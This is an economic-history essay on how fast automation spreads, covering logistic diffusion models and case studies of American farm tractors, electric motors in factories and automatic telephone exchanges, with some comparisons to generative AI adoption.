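# How fast digital automation spreads in physical workplaces and healthcare

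## What it means for a technology to spread, and how the speed is measured

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through all its possible users, including the changes in work that its use requires. Sociologists and economists have studied it since the 1930s, mostly for things such as seed corn, postage stamps, locomotives and steel furnaces. Digital automation (software, AI and robots that take over part of people's work) differs from these because software can improve within months, while hospitals, warehouses and roads tend to change over years or decades. A system that works in a demonstration can take years to change a hospital ward or a warehouse.

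### From invention to diffusion

A demonstration comes early in the long process of developing and spreading a technology. In the 1930s, the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter divided that process into invention, innovation and diffusion. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies this scheme to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, and *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on that work by Second Thoughts, describes four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as a way of training a model. Innovation turns the method into a product that does a job people need done. Adoption is the first use of the product by a person, firm or hospital. Diffusion covers the product's spread to everyone else who could use it, along with the new procedures, laws and habits that make it useful to them.

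The gaps between stages can be long, as in the example of nuclear power in *Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1997). Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated a controlled chain reaction in 1942. The first commercial plant in the United States opened sixteen years later at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Roughly forty years after that, about a hundred reactors supplied some 20% of the country's electricity.

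The stages also overlap, because makers learn things from use that they could not learn from tests. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after about three hours of playing against itself. Nobody can train a hospital ward system that way, because the experience has to come from wards. Epic, which makes hospital record software, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but Second Thoughts recounts that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

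People who expect faster change argue that earlier technologies forced firms to rebuild jobs around them, whereas a flexible enough AI might fit into jobs as they are. Second Thoughts also gives this argument. If it is right, the last stage would shrink most. The argument is stronger for office software than for a robot that needs wider aisles.

### Exposure, adoption and intensity of use

Claims about speed often conflict because they rely on different measures. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could technically perform, whatever the cost. An index of robot exposure ranks occupations this way. Adoption is a measure of who has the technology, and intensity of use is how much of the relevant work adopters do with it. A warehouse might have high exposure because machines exist for most of its tasks, and count as an adopter because it bought two robots, yet still move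 nearly all its boxes by hand.

A technology's spread can look very different when measured by users than by hours of use. An early survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan uses this contrast to argue that adoption figures overstate its spread. The same survey work found that generative AI reached 40% of adults in two years, while the personal computer had reached 20% three years after its first mass-market product. But computers were expensive, and the comparison leaves out hours of use, which could reverse the ranking.

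Hybrid corn, seed bred by crossing different strains, spread across the United States from the early 1930s. It yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed, but almost no farmers planted all their corn acreage with it when they first tried it (Griliches, 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*). Here too, the share of farmers who had tried the seed was therefore higher than the share of corn land planted with it.

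The difference between adopting a technology and using it heavily matters for whole countries too. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) separates the adoption lag, the time between an invention and its first use in a country (47 years on average in its data), from the amount of use that follows. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures that amount by how many years a country is behind the United States. In 1970, 32 of the 112 countries with data had cars, but no more per person than the United States had in 1908, the year of the first Model T.

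### The logistic curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again near its ceiling. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here F(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The midpoint t0 is the date at which F reaches half of K and grows fastest. The growth rate r, measured per year, sets how steep the curve is, and exp is the exponential function.

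The usual measure of speed is the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which depends only on r. At F = 0.1K the denominator is 10, so exp(−r(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln(9)/r. At F = 0.9K the exponential is 1/9, so t = t0 + ln(9)/r. The difference is 2 ln(9)/r = ln(81)/r, or about 4.4/r.

Adoption takes 22 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K, when r = 0.2, and 5.5 years when r = 0.8. It grows fastest at the midpoint of the curve, by rK/4 a year, so its yearly gain peaks at 5% of the ceiling at the slower rate and 20% at the faster one.

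Actual cases vary widely around such figures. Grubler studied 265 processes of change in the United States and found that going from 10% to 90% took a mean of 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42. The most common durations were between 15 and 30 years. The canal network took 31 years, the railways 55 and surfaced roads 64, whereas cars replaced horses on the roads in 12. His sample also includes changes such as those in literacy and infant mortality, so the mean is a loose guide to how fast machines spread.

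Some of the apparent disagreement about speed comes only from different conventions. Levinson, in *The ‘b’s’ Knees*, shows that several common rules for dating the fast phase of a logistic curve amount to choosing different percentages of the ceiling. One rule marks the phase from 21% to 79%, another from 12% to 88%. For the same curve with r = 0.2, the phase lasts about 13 years under the first rule, 20 under the second, and 22 under the usual rule.

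The ceiling is harder to estimate. While F is far below K, the logistic is almost a plain exponential, which has no ceiling, so early data can fit a ceiling of 20% nearly as well as one of 100%. Low ceilings do occur. Griliches put the ceiling for hybrid corn at 30 to 60% of acreage in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were so low and variable that the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land. The early phase is also long. At r = 0.2, a technology at 1% of its ceiling still needs 23 years to reach the midpoint.

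### Why adoption takes time: information or cost

In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to the adoption of hybrid corn in each state and crop-reporting district, then asked why the curves differed. He described each curve by its origin (the date at which hybrids reached 10% of acreage), its slope and its ceiling. The origin depended largely on seed companies. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and companies went first where the market was dense, so parts of Iowa reached 10% in the mid-1930s and parts of Alabama more than a decade later. The slope depended on farmers, who adopted hybrids fastest where the extra yield was worth most.

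Why didn't every farmer switch as soon as good seed was on sale? Griliches thought that farmers doubted the new seed and needed time to become convinced, and that a larger gain shortened the time. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, made a formal model for industrial firms out of a similar idea. In this information model, non-users learn about a technology from users. Let P be the share who have adopted. If people meet at random, the chance that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P), so adoption grows as

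dP/dt = rP(1 − P)

Few meetings between users and non-users spread the news at the start, when there are few users, or at the end, when few people are left to persuade. The solution of the equation is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

Mansfield tested the model on twelve innovations in coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, reports that the time for half of the larger firms to adopt ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and slower when they required a larger investment relative to a firm's assets. The statistical fit was almost perfect, but a regression with six coefficients and twelve data points should fit well. One outlier, tin cans, changed the estimates somewhat but not their direction.

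The economic historian Paul David assumed instead that everyone already knows about a new technology. In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003), he looks back at his earlier work on the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that saved labour in the grain harvest in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, so it paid only above a certain acreage of grain. Large farms bought first, and smaller ones followed once wages had risen relative to the cost of the machine and the design had improved.

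In the threshold model, each user adopts a technology once the gain exceeds the cost, and users differ in size and in the wages they pay. Suppose a machine costs $30,000 a year, including installation and upkeep. At a wage of $20 an hour, it is cost-competitive, meaning cheaper than paying a person for the same work, only at sites where it saves more than 1,500 hours a year. At $30 an hour, the threshold is 1,000 hours. Falling machine prices and rising wages both lower the threshold, so the machine becomes profitable at more sites each year.

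This too can produce a logistic curve. David shows that adoption is exactly logistic, with r = γλ, if the sizes of users follow a log-logistic distribution (many small users and a long tail of big ones) with shape parameter γ, and the break-even size falls at a constant rate λ per year. With γ = 2 and a break-even size falling 10% a year, r is 0.2 and the spread takes the familiar 22 years, even though every user was fully informed from the first day.

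A good fit to an S-curve therefore does not show which of the two explanations is right. The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* presents them as the leading competing explanations, under the names epidemic model and probit model. They imply different remedies for slow adoption. Demonstrations and published trials speed up adoption when users lack information, but another demonstration won't help a small hospital for which the machine isn't worth its price. That hospital will adopt only if the machine gets cheaper, labour gets more expensive or it receives a subsidy.

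The better evidence is who adopts first and what leads late adopters to follow. In the three American cases that Stokey reviews in detail, differences in profitability drove the pattern. Even hybrid corn, the standard example of learning from neighbours, is less simple than it seems. To get the full yield, a farmer needed fertiliser and tanks to hold it, more water, a way to suppress weeds, and enough credit to survive a bad harvest. David counts these needs against the idea that the seed paid equally well for everyone. Economists call such spending complementary investment, and a well-informed farmer could add up the costs and reasonably decline. Learning and differences in profitability probably both matter in most cases, but the threshold model explains more about expensive equipment in workplaces of very different sizes.

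### How long the old machines last

The equipment already in place also limits how fast a technology can spread. If forklifts last 15 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners replace them only when they wear out, then one in fifteen, or about 7%, is replaced each year. Even if every buyer chooses the new type from the first day, the changeover takes 15 years. If only half of buyers choose it, about 3% of the stock changes to the new type each year.

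Capital turnover, the rate at which equipment wears out and owners replace it, also limits r. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% rises by r/4 a year at its midpoint. If owners adopt the technology only when they replace machines, and replace one fifteenth of them each year, r cannot exceed about 0.27, and adoption takes at least 16 years to rise from 10% to 90%. An r of 0.8 would require machines that wear out within five years.

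The history of the car fits this reasoning fairly well. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, spread through the American car fleet in 12 years, as fast as cars had earlier replaced horses. Grubler thinks this is probably because cars and working horses both last about ten to twelve years. Buildings and infrastructure last far longer, and he expects changes that depend on them to take from several decades to a century. A robot that can work only in a redesigned building would therefore spread at this slower pace.

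Owners can exceed the limit by scrapping machines early, when the savings from the new type cover the full cost of replacement. According to Stokey, diesels rose from about 10% of American locomotives in 1945 to almost 90% in 1955, or 8 percentage points a year. Unless steam locomotives lasted only about 12 years, railroads must have been retiring them early or making purchases they had put off. Stokey suggests that the Depression and the war may have delayed purchases, which makes the second explanation plausible; the first American diesel had entered service in 1925. Software that runs on existing computers mostly avoids this limit, which is one reason to expect it to spread faster than robots.

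### Three kinds of friction

Factors other than prices and wear also delay adoption. Narayanan identifies separate limits on speed at each stage, from unreliable products to slow-moving laws, and most of them fall into three groups. Any of these limits can delay the start of an adoption curve, flatten it or lower its ceiling.

- Technical friction: the system is not reliable enough outside test conditions, or does not suit the site.
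- Organisational friction: managers must change layouts, procedures and staff training before the system pays, which adds an integration cost on top of the purchase price.
- Regulatory friction: the law forbids or restricts the use, nobody has settled who is liable for errors, or insurers offer no reimbursement, the payment that hospitals and doctors receive for a medical service.

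## The farm tractor in the United States

Farm tractors, which pull and power ploughs, planters, harvesters and other implements, took about half a century to replace horses and mules on American farms. Petrol-driven models first went on sale in 1902, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. These early models weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and could plough only hard, dry ground. In 1910 American farmers had more than 24 million horses and mules and about 1,000 petrol-driven tractors, according to Steckel and White's *Engines of Growth* (2012).

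Manufacturers then made tractors smaller, cheaper and more versatile. Ford's Fordson, the first successful small model, went on sale in 1917, and in 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. In 1925 International Harvester released the Farmall, which could also weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. Rubber tyres followed in 1932, and a smaller general-purpose model in 1934. Although farmers took a long time to buy tractors, Steckel and White estimate that mechanised farming was worth 8% of national output in 1954, compared with an economy that still farmed with the power technology of 1910.

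### The curve from 1910 to 1960

Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, compiled these figures from the farm census and Department of Agriculture data.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 79.9% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 71.5% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 54.0% | 88% |
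| 1959 | 72.3% | 30.6% | 97% (1960) |

The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Farmers had about one million tractors in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960, with growth pausing during the Depression. By 1969, 81% of farms had a tractor. If that was the ceiling, the share of farms with a tractor took about 34 years, from 1926 to 1960, to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. This was slightly faster than the 41-year mean in Grubler's sample.

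Tractors' share of pulling power rose much earlier than the share of farms that owned one, because large farms bought first and a tractor could pull more than a team of horses. Hybrid corn and generative AI followed the opposite pattern, with the number of adopters rising ahead of the intensity of use. The power column measures capacity, so it may overstate how much of the work tractors did. About four in five farms that owned a tractor in 1940 still kept horses or mules. A quarter of all farms had no tractor, horses or mules, and Olmstead and Rhode think many of these farms hired contractors who brought their own machines.

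Comparisons with the present depend on how tractor adoption is measured. The Economist's *Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence* compares AI in firms to the tractor, stating that 4% of farms had one in 1920 and less than half "even by the 1950s". Less than half did in 1950, but the 1954 census found tractors on 60% of farms. Tractors also already supplied nearly nine-tenths of pulling power by 1950.

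### A break-even farm size

The threshold model applies to the tractor much as it did to the reaper. Let F be the yearly cost of owning the tractor, h the hours of labour it saves per acre, and w the hourly wage. Let c be the value of the horse feed it saves per acre, minus the cost of its fuel. The break-even size is then

A* = F / (hw + c)

As an illustration, suppose the tractor's fixed cost, F, is $300 a year and the wage is 25 cents an hour. On each acre, the tractor saves 6 hours of labor and $1.00 of feed but uses 50 cents of fuel. That saves $1.50 in wages and 50 cents in feed net of fuel, or $2.00 an acre, so the tractor breaks even at 150 acres. If the wage doubles to 50 cents, the saving rises to $3.50 an acre and the break-even size falls to about 86 acres. A farmer with 100 acres should therefore buy the tractor at the higher wage but not at the lower one.

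By calculations of this kind, American farmers seemed slow to buy tractors. Sally Clarke (1991) put the break-even size in the Corn Belt in 1929 at 100 acres, and found that only about half the farms above that size owned a tractor. She attributed this to a shortage of credit, and argued that New Deal price supports and loans started the surge of buying in the 1930s. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, doubts the credit explanation. Around 1930, roughly 80% of Midwestern farms had a car and only 25% had a tractor, although Ford and International Harvester both offered credit to tractor buyers. Farmers in the Dakotas led the country in buying tractors in the 1920s, despite a collapse in wheat prices and foreclosure rates near 50%.

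### Rising wages and better machines

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked whether profit-seeking alone could produce the observed curve, without any barriers to adoption. In their model, a representative farm rents land, labour, horses and tractors at market prices and chooses the most profitable mix. Nobody lacks credit or information, and no farm is too small to use a tractor, because it can rent one for part of the time.

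The capital cost of using a tractor for a year is what its owner loses by holding it:

q = p(t) − p(t+1) / (1 + r)

Here p(t) is the tractor's price now, p(t+1) is the price of the same tractor a year later, and r is the interest rate. In another invented example, a $1,000 tractor that will sell for $800 next year costs $238 to hold for the year at 5% interest. If a better model is about to appear and cut the resale value to $700, the cost rises to $333. Rapid improvement therefore gives farmers a reason to wait before buying.

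Manuelli and Seshadri measured that improvement by relating the prices of tractors sold between 1920 and 1955 to their horsepower, weight, fuel cost and other features, using 1,345 observations. The quality of the average tractor more than doubled over the period, while its real price rose only modestly. Real farm wages stayed flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took more labour than working with tractors, so the wage rise of the 1940s made horses expensive to use just as tractor adoption sped up.

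Given actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely matches the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, including the S-shaped growth. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts too few in every decade, with the largest shortfall after 1940.

This close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some parameters to make the model match the stocks of tractors and horses, relative to output, in 1910 and 1960. They also estimated how easily tractors replace horses from the same history that the model reproduces, and adjusted productivity to match farm output. In the model, horses also disappear faster after 1940 than they did on real farms. The model does show that adoption could have been this slow even if farmers made no mistakes and faced no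 barriers, but it doesn't rule out that some did face barriers. It also takes the pace of improvement in tractors as given, so it doesn't explain why good tractors took so long to arrive.

### Tractors that could do only some of the work

Gross's explanation starts with the limits of early tractors, which sat low and had fixed wheels, so they crushed growing corn when farmers tried to weed with them. A 1922 study he cites found that tractors could do 77% of field operations for common grains such as wheat but only 38% for row crops such as corn. According to the study, a corn farm with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining jobs, while five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor.

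In the break-even example, suppose the tractor can do only half the field work, so it saves 3 hours of labor and burns 25 cents of fuel an acre. The farmer must keep the horses and saves no feed. At a wage of 25 cents an hour, the net saving is 50 cents an acre, and the break-even size rises from 150 acres to 600.

If this account is right, tractors should have spread first where farmers grew wheat, and reached corn country after the Farmall. Gross tested this with census data on about 1,000 Midwestern counties, comparing changes in tractor ownership by the share of farmland each county had in wheat or corn in 1925. Between 1925 and 1930, counties with 10 percentage points more of their land in wheat gained about 4 points more in tractor ownership, while extra corn land made almost no difference. Between 1930 and 1940, counties with 10 points more of their land in corn gained about 4 points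 more, and extra wheat land made almost no difference. In North Dakota, a wheat state, 44% of farms had a tractor in 1930, compared with 29% in Iowa, a corn state. By 1940 the shares were 59% and 55%.

The contrast between the crops remained after controls for farm size, horses, mortgage debt, distance from manufacturers' branches and New Deal spending. The mechanical corn picker, which needed a tractor to drive it, cannot explain the change either, because only about 10% of Iowa farms had one in 1940. The contrast also appears in the age of the tractors in use that year. Owners in wheat counties were much more likely to have a model from before 1930, while owners in corn counties were much more likely to have one from after 1935.

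Nearly a third of farms in Iowa and Illinois had a tractor by 1930, more than twice the national share. Some of these tractors were already Farmalls, and many other owners probably ploughed with the tractor and kept horses for other work. The limited range of jobs early tractors could do reduced sales in corn country but did not prevent them. Gross therefore goes too far when he writes that early tractors could not replace horses on corn farms at any price.

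Gross attributes part of the delay to the manufacturers. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project that became the Farmall, and it survived only because the company's president provided special funding. Ford had no such project. Gross argues that a tractor maker earns too little from a general-purpose design, because the makers of ploughs and harvesters also profit from it. He estimates that if corn counties had kept pace with wheat counties, 32% of Midwestern farms would have had a tractor in 1930 instead of 26%. The labour saved would have equalled about 10% of the region's hired farm work that year. By 1940, the difference in ownership would have almost disappeared.

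Gross criticises Manuelli and Seshadri for treating tractor quality as a single national number, when the same tractor could be a good buy in North Dakota and a poor one in Iowa. The objection is sound, but the two accounts are largely compatible. In both accounts, farmers respond sensibly to the machines available, and Gross adds that those machines could have been improved sooner.

### Horses, feed and farm size

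Olmstead and Rhode give more weight to the falling cost of horses. As farmers bought tractors, demand for horses fell, and the real price of a mature horse in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level. Tractors also freed land that had grown feed, which lowered crop prices and made the remaining horses cheaper to keep. Tractor sales therefore made further sales a little harder. If the feed saving in the example halves to 50 cents an acre, the tractor's net saving falls to $1.50 an acre and the break-even size rises from 150 acres to 200.

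This effect also reached regions with few tractors. In the East South Central states, which include Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices there had already halved since 1920 as northern farms and cities got rid of their animals. Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped horses they had accepted as trade-ins to the South to keep them off the local market.

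Manuelli and Seshadri dispute the importance of horse prices. When they hold horse prices at their 1910 level, their model's adoption curve hardly changes, because the animals are a small part of the cost of farming with horses. This test addresses only the weaker part of Olmstead and Rhode's case, since feed is the larger expense in their argument and a model of one national farm cannot represent movements between regions.

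The two pairs of economists also differ over farm size, which plays no part in the main version of Manuelli and Seshadri's model. Olmstead and Rhode used a pair of equations to estimate how farm size and tractor ownership affected each other, with data on 48 states in eight census years from 1920 to 1959. They found that 10% more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor (the number of farms with one divided by the number without) by about 8%, and that tractor ownership in turn led to larger farms. In the Dakotas, 44% of early buyers added land, on average 139 acres. Farmers below the break-even size could also plough neighbours' land for a fee, as many owners of small farms did. A threshold calculated from a farmer's existing acreage can therefore be misleading.

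Growth in farm size nevertheless explains only about 8% of the rise in the odds of tractor ownership between 1920 and 1959. Falling tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explain another 22%, though the estimates behind that figure are imprecise. Most of the rest comes from changes common to all states in a given year, which include better tractors and wider knowledge of them. Tractor quality, which Manuelli and Seshadri emphasize, may therefore have contributed, as may learning.

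Olmstead and Rhode also show that farmers decided to switch to tractors long before they finished switching. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of new pulling capacity, except in the worst years of the Depression. Breeders cut back so far that by 1931 they were producing about half the colts needed to maintain the population, and the average age of farm horses and mules rose from 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Much of the later delay therefore came from farmers continuing to work the animals they had. This doesn't explain all of it, because if every farmer had stopped replacing horses in 1925, few would have remained by 1945 even if they lived for 20 years, yet 64% of farms still had horses or mules then.

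### When slowness does point to a barrier

A farmer makes no mistake by refusing a machine that does half the job when hired help is cheap. Slow adoption alone therefore does not prove that users lack information or credit, nor does it when a robot costs more than the wages it would save. Finding a barrier requires comparing places where the machine and the work were alike but something else differed.

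In 1940, 21% of farms in Texas and Oklahoma had a tractor, compared with 4% in the rest of the South, excluding Delaware and Maryland. Farmers in both areas could buy the same tractors. Gross, following the economic historian Warren Whatley, points to labour contracts. No machine could yet pick cotton well, so growers needed many workers at harvest. Growers in Texas could hire migrant pickers for the season, while those further east relied on year-long tenancies and sharecropping, in which families farmed a plot for part of the crop. Planters who had to keep those families until harvest saved almost nothing by ploughing with a tractor in spring.

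## Electric motors in factories and automatic telephone exchanges

Farmers could use tractors in their existing fields, but factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s gained little until they also changed their buildings, their machines and the order of the work. Those changes took American manufacturing about thirty years. AT&T took twice as long to replace its telephone operators, although it owned the exchanges and made its own equipment.

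### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A nineteenth-century factory usually ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. The whole system turned all day, however few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory. Turning the shafts alone used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

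Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Edison began selling power. Early installations replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the old shafts for 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the belts, pulleys and layout stayed the same.

The next arrangement, group drive, gave each group of machines a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Managers could stop one department while the others ran, and put related machines in the same shop. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of the total, which gave owners little reason to replace a working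 steam engine.

Unit drive put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. It usually cost more to install because each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, and together the motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group. The benefit came from new ways of working. Managers could place machines in the order of production, and cranes could travel overhead where belts had been. Operators controlled speeds more precisely, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts. Buteau explains in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* that because roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, firms could move from multi-storey buildings to light, single-storey ones laid out along the flow of materials.

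Handling materials took more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate cited by Damron (2025) in *Gains from factory electrification*. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figures probably overrepresent successes, because they came from manufacturers who described their experiences at technical meetings.

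### Why the gains came in the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show motors spreading steadily for thirty years, while productivity rose sharply only in the last ten.

| Year | Motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of labour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
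| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

A logistic curve through the first and last of these shares, with a ceiling of 100%, rises from 10% to 90% in about 31 years, close to the 34 years for tractor ownership. Output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the next decade.

Unit drive came late partly because toolmakers built their machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive. Many small firms also could not afford a power plant and had to wait for the electric utilities. Factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it. Utilities also advised manufacturers, and in 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend them motors and do the engineering and installation work for free.

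Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive and purchased power spread most easily in new plants. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David compared electrification with the slow payoff from computers and blamed the delay mainly on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Faster, Please!, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). Capital turnover limits how fast a technology can spread, and the limit is severe when the asset is a building.

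Economists often measure such gains by total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 1999) found that manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for more than 25 years, then by about 6% a year from 1919 to 1929. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of motors that drove tools and machinery directly on the factory floor.

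David also gives an algebraic reason to expect late gains. A cost-saving technology contributes most to productivity growth only after half its potential users have adopted it. Adoption is fastest at the midpoint of a logistic curve, and average costs have fallen by then, so each further saving is a larger fraction of the remaining cost.

### How much of the surge came from motors

Growth of 6% a year compounds to 79% over a decade. Even if every factory in the country had switched to unit drive in the 1920s and gained Crocker's 30%, motors would account for less than half of that growth. According to Damron, David's 1990 paper and a later one by Bakker and colleagues similarly attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing TFP to electrification.

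Other causes must therefore have mattered at least as much. The economist Richard Langlois (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023) points out that productivity grew across many sectors in the 1920s. He credits this growth less to any particular technology than to America's willingness to let new firms and methods destroy old ones. David and Wright did not offer a purely technological explanation either. A further weakness is that nobody collected comprehensive data on how factories distributed their power, so Devine had to date the spread of unit drive indirectly, from engineers' debates, textbooks, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities.

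*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger reason to doubt that productivity gains from electrification were delayed. It used data on industries in American counties from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that had needed more or less energy before electrification, in places nearer to or further from early hydroelectric plants. Labour productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived, and the gains lasted. Firms soon invested in more capital and reorganised their work.

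These results are compatible with slow national diffusion, because many places waited years for cheap power. They fit less well with the popular version of David's account, in which managers owned motors for decades before they thought of moving the machines. David's own account fits the results better because the delay he describes was mainly in adoption.

Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina support an explanation based on costs. The share of the state's textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Manufacturers who electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those who did not. Mills that ran on steam were more likely to switch than mills that had already paid for waterpower, and mills within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to switch. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners,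 which suggests that some owners lacked capital. The records show whether a mill used electricity but not how its motors drove the machines, so they are not enough to determine how much unit drive contributed.

Ristuccia and Solomou found that the productivity gains from electricity varied widely between countries and industries, and concluded that such technologies are a poor basis for predicting growth. The economist Jack Triplett objected to the comparison with computers because computer prices fell much faster than the price of electric power. David replied that power prices fell by 6.8% a year in the decade after about 1902 and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, compared with an estimated 7.9% a year for computer services from 1987 to 1993. Triplett thought the estimate for computers was too low. David himself warned against using the history of the dynamo to predict the future of computers.

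### Replacing the telephone operator

Telephone operators originally connected calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch that connected calls without an operator. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why a firm with ample capital and its own equipment factory took nearly a century to replace its manual exchanges.

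Technical limits explain part of the delay. Some independent companies adopted Strowger's switch early, especially for small rural exchanges that could not afford an operator around the clock. AT&T's own trials in the early 1900s produced no worthwhile savings. Automatic switches did not match operators on speed and errors until around 1917, and AT&T then began to recommend them for large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

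The rest of the explanation is that the operator did more than connect calls. She timed them and wrote the tickets the company used for billing. She also helped callers who had the wrong number or needed the police. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, which a dial with only numbers could not handle. AT&T solved this by assigning letters to the numbers on the dial, so that callers could enter the first three characters of the exchange's name.

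Every customer in an area converted to automatic exchanges needed a new handset, a new directory and instruction in dialling. Engineers had to rewire exchanges, and sometimes put up new buildings, while keeping the new equipment connected to exchanges that still used operators. State regulators had to approve new prices because the telephone company's costs had moved from wages to machinery.

Feigenbaum and Gross capture this interdependence in a model of a firm with n activities, such as billing and repairs. Each activity has a task of its own and also depends on one shared task, here switching. The cost of an activity is

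g = 1 − (α/2)(s + a) − βm

Here s is 1 if switching is automatic and 0 if it is manual, and a is defined the same way for the activity's own task. The term m is 1 when both tasks use the same method and 0 when they differ. Automating one task saves α/2, and matching methods saves β.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. When every task is manual, an activity costs 0.85. If the firm automates only switching, the cost rises to 0.90, because the firm saves 0.10 but loses 0.15 when the methods no longer match. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 0.65. But it must then pay to convert n + 1 tasks instead of one, so it will wait until the machines are good or cheap enough to justify the full cost of conversion. The model assumes that matching has value and does not measure how much, so it shows how a delay could arise but does not prove that this is why the delay lasted thirty years.

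Feigenbaum and Gross used census data to compare employment in cities before and after their telephone exchanges changed to dial. They describe the fall in the number of operators as nearly 50%, but their coefficient of −0.443 is in logarithms and corresponds to a fall of about 36%. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. The numbers of clerks, mechanics, managers and electrical engineers grew, though from small bases.

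### Why large cities switched first

Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's total in 1930 and 60% in 1940, yet the last conversions came almost forty years later. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this long tail to the size of local markets. Q subscribers can make Q(Q − 1)/2 different connections, so a city with 45,000 of them has more than a billion. If automation saves an amount k per possible connection and costs F to install, it pays when kQ²/2 exceeds F. The break-even number of subscribers is therefore approximately

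Q* = √(2F/k)

A city ten times as large saves a hundred times as much. Automatic exchanges also spread slowly to small towns because the break-even size is proportional to the square root of F/k. Halving the installation cost of a tractor would halve the break-even farm size, but F/k must fall by three quarters to halve the break-even size of a telephone exchange.

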